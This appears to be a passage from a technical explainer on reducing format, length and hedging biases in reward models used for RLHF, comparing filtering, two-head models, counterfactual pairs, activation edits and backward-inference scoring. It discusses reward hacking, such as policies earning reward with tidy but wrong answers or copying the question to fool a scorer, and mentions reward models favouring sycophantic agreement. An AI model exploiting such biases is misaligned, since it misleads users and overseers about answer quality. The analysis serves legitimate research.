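The Git example shows how much separating form from correctness could achieve. Answer T (wrong, five steps) had a reward 0.24 higher than answer S (right, one line), and answer U (right, five steps) had a reward 0.62 higher than T. T and U have the same layout, so correctness accounts for the 0.62. If the effects of layout and correctness simply add up, the five steps raise the reward by 0.24 + 0.62 = 0.86. Subtracting exactly 0.86 from the reward of every five-step answer would put S ahead of T by 0.62. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the trained policy would then favour S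 over T by nearly 500 to 1, instead of favouring T by 11 to 1.

Being right is worth 0.62 only because 30% of the invented raters check the commands. If only 5% did, it would be worth 0.10, and even a perfect remedy would leave S ahead by less than 3 to 1. The remedy would also give U no advantage over S, which is unfair if the steps help some readers.

### Deleting formatted answers

The simplest remedy is filtering, which removes formatted answers from the preference data so that the reward model can't learn to score them higher. Zhang and colleagues deleted the 57% of their 71,600 pairs in which either answer contained bold text or a list.

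The table compares the result with a reward model trained on all the data and with a two-head model (described below). The last four columns give accuracy on parts of RewardBench.

| Reward model | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
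| Two heads | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Filtering removed the preference for formatting, but accuracy fell by four to eight points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller dataset. The deleted answers may also have differed from the rest, perhaps by being longer or more technical. Training a model after deleting a random 57% of pairs would have helped to separate the two causes.

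In another experiment, filtering also failed to stop formatting from increasing. The researchers used a reward model trained on filtered data to choose DPO training pairs for the chat version of Llama 3, which already used bold text and lists often. After training, the chat model used both even more often.

### Giving format its own score

A two-head reward model keeps all the data but gives each answer two scores, one for quality and one for format. Lichang Chen and colleagues introduced the design in 2024 as ODIN, to counter bias toward longer answers, and Zhang and colleagues extended it to bold text and lists.

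During training, the sum of the two scores has to predict people's choices. If w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one, the usual Bradley-Terry penalty becomes

−log sigmoid(r_quality(w) + r_format(w) − r_quality(l) − r_format(l))

A second penalty decides which score gets the credit for formatting:

|ρ(r_quality, n)| − ρ(r_format, n)

Here n is the number of list items or bold words in an answer, and ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The first term is smallest when the quality score has no correlation with n, and the second when the format score rises in step with n. The researchers multiplied this penalty by 0.1 or 0.2 and added it to the first. After training, the developer discards the format score and uses the quality score alone. (The paper names the format score as the one it keeps, which appears to be a slip.)

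The best version of this method reduced the reward model's preference for lists from 92.5% to 54%. Bold text was harder to correct for because it appeared in fewer than 2% of answers. If 1% of answers contain bold text, a batch of 128 has none about 28% of the time, which leaves the correlation undefined. The researchers therefore grouped answers with bold text into the same batches and skipped the second penalty in the others. Correcting for bold text lowered accuracy on chat questions from 98.3% to 84.2% without this grouping, but only to 98.0% with it.

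Using two heads appears to reduce accuracy very little in the table, but the accuracy test leaves out every pair in which only one answer has bold text or a list. The test therefore can't show whether the quality score now penalises errors in tidy answers, or fails to reward lists that readers need. A correlation of zero rules out only a linear relationship, so the reward could still favour three bullets over both none and ten.

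Zhang and colleagues then used the corrected reward model to rank eight released models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose two places and Llama 3 70B fell three. This shows how the correction changes a ranking, but not what a policy would learn from the corrected reward model.

### Training pairs in which the structured answer loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues added training data instead of deleting it. They took pairs from the Skywork dataset in which neither answer had a given feature, such as a list, and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer. The original preferred answer kept its label as the better of the two. They then mixed these new pairs with some ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena and trained existing reward models further on the combined data.

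Averaged over the five features they studied, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Overall RewardBench scores barely changed. The average hides a split:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 points |
| Structure | +4.7 points |

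For structure, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this over-correction, because the original models already chose structured answers about as often as people did. The rise is about five pairs in a hundred, so some of it could be chance.

Building the pairs this way makes over-correction likely. The structured answer loses in every new pair, so a reward model can learn that structure is bad when it should learn that structure is irrelevant. Suppose that in 1,000 of the original pairs only one answer contains a list, and that answer wins 655 times, the same proportion as in the Skywork sample. Adding 310 pairs in which the list loses would even the count at 655 each. Adding more would make lists a sign of the worse answer. A safer method might also add lists to some preferred answers.

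The trial also raises the question of what a corrected reward model should aim for. Zhang and colleagues want it to choose the formatted version 50% of the time when nothing else differs. Bharadwaj and colleagues want it to match people, who chose structure far more often than that, so a model can't fully meet both targets. The 50% target makes more sense for bold text added to a finished answer, and matching people makes more sense for steps that they need in order to follow a procedure, provided that they like the steps for that reason.

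### Removing a direction from the activations

Retraining a reward model takes a lot of compute, so several groups have tried to correct reward models after training. A reward model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, called activations, and the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. Fein and colleagues look for a direction in the activations that corresponds to the answer's length and remove the component along it.

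To find the direction, they average the activations of verbose correct solutions, subtract the average for concise correct ones, and scale the result to length 1. If p is this direction and h is an answer's activations, the corrected activations are

h − (p · h)p

where p · h measures how far h extends along p.

An invented example with two activations instead of thousands shows the effect. Suppose the reward is the first activation minus the second. A concise correct solution has activations (3, 1) and a verbose correct one has (6, 5). Their difference, (3, 4), has length 5, so p is (0.6, 0.8). For the verbose solution, p · h is 6 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7.6. Subtracting 7.6p, or (4.56, 6.08), from its activations leaves (1.44, −1.08).

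| Solution | Activations | Reward | Corrected activations | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise | (3, 1) | 2.0 | (1.44, −1.08) | 2.52 |
| Correct, verbose | (6, 5) | 1.0 | (1.44, −1.08) | 2.52 |
| Wrong | (2, 0.5) | 1.5 | (1.04, −0.78) | 1.82 |

The original reward scores the wrong solution higher than the verbose correct one. After the correction, the two correct solutions tie and the wrong one scores lowest. But the method removes everything that lies along p, so if clearer explanations also moved answers in that direction, the reward model would stop rewarding clarity.

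On real reward models, Fein and colleagues measured how often a correct solution beat an incorrect one of ordinary length:

| Reward model | Concise correct solution, before and after | Verbose correct solution, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5%, 45.8% | 83.7%, 46.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2%, 75.3% | 67.7%, 69.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3%, 78.9% | 67.5%, 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9%, 84.5% | 71.0%, 81.4% |
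| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2%, 81.9% | 56.2%, 75.5% |

The same operation corrected opposite faults. DeBERTa had rewarded length, and its accuracy fell to roughly chance when that bias was removed, which fairly reflects its ability to judge mathematics. The newer models had penalised length, and three of them regained most of the accuracy they had lost. The gain for Skywork-Llama-8B was too small to be statistically reliable. A fixed length penalty couldn't correct both faults, because it would increase the newer models' bias against long answers.

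Outside the test it was designed for, the correction slightly lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2, from 70.1% to 69.3%. It slightly raised average accuracy, from 62.1% to 62.8%, when the reward models chose the best of 64 solutions to school mathematics problems. For open-ended questions, the researchers calculated a new direction from similar questions rather than reusing the mathematics one, so a developer may need a different direction for each kind of task.

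They also applied the method to hedging, which reduced the average loss of accuracy when a correct answer is hedged from 22.6 points to about zero. As a side effect, on mathematics questions that Skywork-Qwen-8B judged correctly, the share of cases in which it scored a plain correct answer above a hedged one fell from 100% to 73.6%. A policy trained on the corrected reward might warn users properly about `--hard` but also express doubt about safe commands.

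Fein and colleagues couldn't use this method to lower the scores reward models give to answers that agree with a user's mistakes without also lowering the scores of answers that agree with a user who is right. They didn't test list formatting. It may be simple enough for one direction to capture, but if that direction also encodes whether an answer gives the steps in order, removing it would discard useful information.

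### Corrections that reverse the bias

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, make smaller edits inside the reward model. They find the individual neurons whose activations best track five features: length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the question, exclamation marks and bold text. When the model scores an answer, they replace those neurons' activations with their medians over 500 benchmark examples. These neurons then no longer respond to the answer's length or use of bold text, while the rest of the model works as before.

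In one example, a false answer with bold text attributes the changing colour of leaves to a made-up "autumn hormone", while a shorter answer explains it correctly. The reward model FsfairX originally scored the false answer slightly higher, at −3.03 against −3.05. After the edit, the false answer scored −3.13 and the correct one −3.06. The original gap was only 0.02, so the example shows that the edit can reverse a near tie.

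The researchers compared their method with two corrections for length. The first subtracts 0.001 from the reward for each character in the answer. The second uses regression to estimate how the reward usually varies with length and subtracts the estimate. They tested all three on RM-Bench, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs and the plainer style in hard ones.

| Correction | GRM, easy | GRM, hard | FsfairX, easy | FsfairX, hard |
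|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| Length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| Length regression | 69.5% | 67.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% |
| Neuron edits | 86.2% | 47.6% | 89.0% | 49.0% |

The regression almost eliminated GRM's sensitivity to style, leaving its easy and hard scores less than three points apart. The same procedure reversed the bias in FsfairX, so that it scored 20 points higher when the correct answer was the plain one and was now penalising answers for elaborate style. Its overall accuracy was 71.3% both before and after, so the average alone would not have shown the change.

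Shinoda and colleagues present the neuron edits as a way to avoid this trade-off. On RM-Bench, the edits avoid it mainly by changing very little. The gap between easy and hard scores shrank from 41 points to 39 for GRM and grew by about one point for FsfairX.

### What shorter answers can lose

Shinoda and colleagues also trained chat models with DPO on pairs chosen by each corrected reward model. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained models' answers with reference answers on AlpacaEval. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B trained with GRM's rewards, with the win rate adjusted for length in the last column.

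| Reward used | Average length in characters | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1,507 | 40.2% | 48.4% |
| GRM | 1,779 | 57.2% | 58.8% |
| GRM with length penalty | 1,400 | 50.0% | 61.5% |
| GRM with length regression | 1,659 | 55.6% | 59.9% |
| GRM with neuron edits | 1,739 | 56.6% | 59.2% |

The length penalty made Gemma's answers shorter than they had been before this round of DPO. It lowered the ordinary win rate but raised the length-controlled one, as it did in the three other pairings of chat model and reward model. The results don't show whether the shorter answers left out something useful or the judge simply favours length. The neuron edits did better in those three pairings, raising both win rates by 1.5 to 4.4 points.

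Suppressing one feature can also strengthen another. In Gemma's answers to a separate set of questions, exclamation marks rose from an average of 0.50 per answer with plain GRM rewards to 0.66 with the length penalty. That increase is trivial, but the same effect has appeared with lists. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further on data meant to remove several other biases, none of which was a preference for lists. Zhang and colleagues found that its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, while its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

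The working shown in a solution is the most serious thing a length penalty can remove. In the test by Fein and colleagues, the verbose mathematics solutions averaged about 300 words more than the concise ones. At six characters a word, a penalty of 0.001 per character would take about 1.8 more off the longer solution's reward, enough to turn even odds into 6 to 1 against it. The penalty is the same whether the extra words are padding or the calculation that led to the answer.

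The effect of penalising visible steps depends on where the model does its reasoning. If it reasons in a separate block that the reward model doesn't see, the penalty affects only the reader, who might still miss the steps when, for example, redoing a Git commit in the right order. If the model has to reason inside the answer, the penalty could make it less accurate. Win rates from an AI judge are a poor way to detect this loss of accuracy. A direct test would compare accuracy on problems with checkable answers before and after adding the penalty, separately for models with and without a reasoning block.

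### Choosing the correction for each dataset

Most of these methods apply one correction everywhere. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) choose among several corrections for each new set of questions. Their list of features includes length, formatting, confidence, hedging, agreement with the user and emojis.

BiasReducer edits the weights that turn activations into a reward and leaves the activations unchanged. This is closely related to removing a direction. In the two-activation example, the weights were 1 and −1. Removing their component along p changes them to 1.12 and −0.84, and applying these to the original activations gives the same corrected rewards of 2.52, 2.52 and 1.82. BiasReducer also has a strength setting for each feature, which lets it remove more or less than the whole component. It chooses the strength that changes rewards most while keeping any loss of accuracy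 on ordinary preference pairs within a fixed limit.

For a new dataset, the method measures how strongly the rewards vary with each feature and how much each edit would change the rewards. It then applies the highest-ranked edit, or a combination of several. It needs the answers and their rewards, but no labels for which answers are better. With 100 examples, it made the same choice as with the full set 89% of the time.

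One test, Arena-StyleConflict, uses Arena votes in which the rejected answer has the stylistic advantage. The table shows accuracy before and after combined edits, along with results on the hard pairs of RM-Bench.

| Reward model | Style conflicts, before and after | RM-Bench hard pairs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.9%, 39.7% | 60.0%, 66.9% |
| GRM-3B | 36.2%, 43.6% | 48.9%, 54.1% |
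| Mistral-7B | 20.3%, 56.1% | 44.6%, 55.4% |
| InternLM2-7B | 50.7%, 69.6% | 58.3%, 63.9% |
| GRM-8B | 34.1%, 45.2% | 50.9%, 63.9% |
| Average | 32.8%, 50.8% | 52.5%, 60.8% |

The large 18-point gain on style conflicts only raises the average from well below chance to about chance. Three of the five models still choose the wrong answer more than half the time. Two methods that retrained the same reward models produced smaller gains of 4.8 and 4.2 points.

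A model that penalised style would also do well on tests like these, since the plainer answer is the correct one. FsfairX reached 80% on RM-Bench's hard pairs this way, but lost accuracy on the easy ones. BiasReducer's limit on lost accuracy makes a bias against style less likely, but the main results don't include the score on easy pairs that would show whether it occurred.

The researchers also used GRPO to train two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the original and edited versions of the Mistral reward model, and had Claude Sonnet 5 assess the answers. Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training with the original reward and 285 with the edited one. Their quality was rated 4.24 out of 10 before training, 4.29 with the original reward and 4.53 with the edited one. Llama-3.2-3B's quality was the same with either reward, but the edited one led to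 fewer unnecessary words and less agreement for its own sake. These results are encouraging, but Mistral was among the reward models that gained most from editing, and the quality ratings don't measure whether the answers are correct.

### Guessing the question from the answer

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) presents FLIP, a method that scores answers without asking a model whether they are good. A small language model takes only the answer as input and predicts the instruction that produced it. The reward is the F1 score, which measures word overlap between the predicted and real instructions as twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both.

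Suppose the Git user wrote "undo my last commit but keep the changes". The model might predict "undo the last commit and keep the changes staged" from answer S. This prediction and the user's request share six words and have 17 in total, so the reward is (2 × 6)/17, or 0.71. The prediction from answer T might be "explain how to safely undo the last commit". It shares four words with the request, and the two have 16 in total, so the reward is (2 × 4)/16, or 0.5. S gets the higher reward because its command shows that the user wanted to keep the changes. Numbered steps don't directly raise the reward, and could lower T's if they lead the model to predict that the user had asked for a guide.

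The weakness is that a wrong answer can still reveal the question. If T's heading repeated the user's request word for word, the model could copy it, and T would get a perfect score. Wang, Brahman and colleagues report that FLIP is robust to common forms of reward hacking, but their main results are consistent with this concern. They tested 13 models with up to eight billion parameters on picking the best of four answers, where guessing would score 25%.

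| Kind of question | FLIP | Best of three ordinary judging methods |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 59.6% | 27.3% |
| Factual accuracy | 27.9% | 20.0% |
| Following precise instructions | 23.3% | 18.0% |
| Mathematics | 27.2% | 21.2% |

FLIP is very good at spotting answers that miss the question but barely better than guessing at spotting false ones. It outperforms small judges on facts and mathematics mostly because they scored below chance. FLIP could stop a policy from earning rewards with polished but irrelevant text, but it is less likely to catch T, which is on topic and wrong only in a single option.

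### Asking about correctness separately

A developer can also score correctness separately from general quality, but the evidence on whether this removes format bias is mixed. In the paired test by Zhang and colleagues, ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several qualities of an answer, showed no preference for lists but nearly always chose bold text. Zephyr, a DPO model trained on UltraFeedback, which includes separate scores from GPT-4, also showed no preference for lists when used as a reward model (50%). Yet the researchers' own reward model, trained on pairs from the same source, strongly preferred lists, so separate scores in the labels don't guarantee that a model will be free of format bias. Zephyr and the researchers' model had different starting points and training methods, and either difference could explain the gap.

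People don't always score form and correctness independently either. Wu and Aji's crowd workers gave much the same verdicts when asked about accuracy alone. A rubric, which lists specific things to check, could help by replacing "is this accurate?" with "does this command keep the user's changes?", but whoever writes that second question has to know enough about Git.

Letting raters run code gives them evidence that doesn't depend on layout, but they can still miss errors. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, programmers who could run code accepted 48% of the trained model's wrong programs. In the Git example, if raters caught the error in T the other 52% of the time, and four in five of the rest chose T for its layout, T would win only 38% (0.48 × 0.8) of comparisons with S. Raters would need to test the commands in a scratch project with uncommitted changes, because otherwise `--hard`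 would appear to work perfectly.

### What each remedy requires

The remedies make different demands on a developer:

| Remedy | Feature named in advance | New data or labels | Retraining the reward model | A check of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Two heads | Yes, and countable | No | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual pairs | Yes | Rewritten answers | Yes | No |
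| Removing a direction | Yes | A few hundred contrasting answers | No | No |
| Neuron edits | Yes | A small labelled set for tuning | No | No |
| BiasReducer | Yes, as a list to choose from | Preference pairs and rewrites | No | No |
| FLIP | No | No | No | No |
| Rubrics, or raters who run code | No | New labels | Yes | Yes |

These methods are limited because someone has to name the feature first, as the rise in OffsetBias's preference for lists shows. Automated methods like the one by Movva and colleagues can suggest features, but a policy may still learn to exploit a bias that nobody listed.

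Developers can use different remedies for different aspects of an answer. For the Git question, a program can test whether the user's changes survive, which decides between S and T without judging style. The reward model then only has to choose between S and U, which are both correct. A moderate preference for steps may be what a beginner needs in that choice, and a correction strong enough to remove it would do more harm than good.
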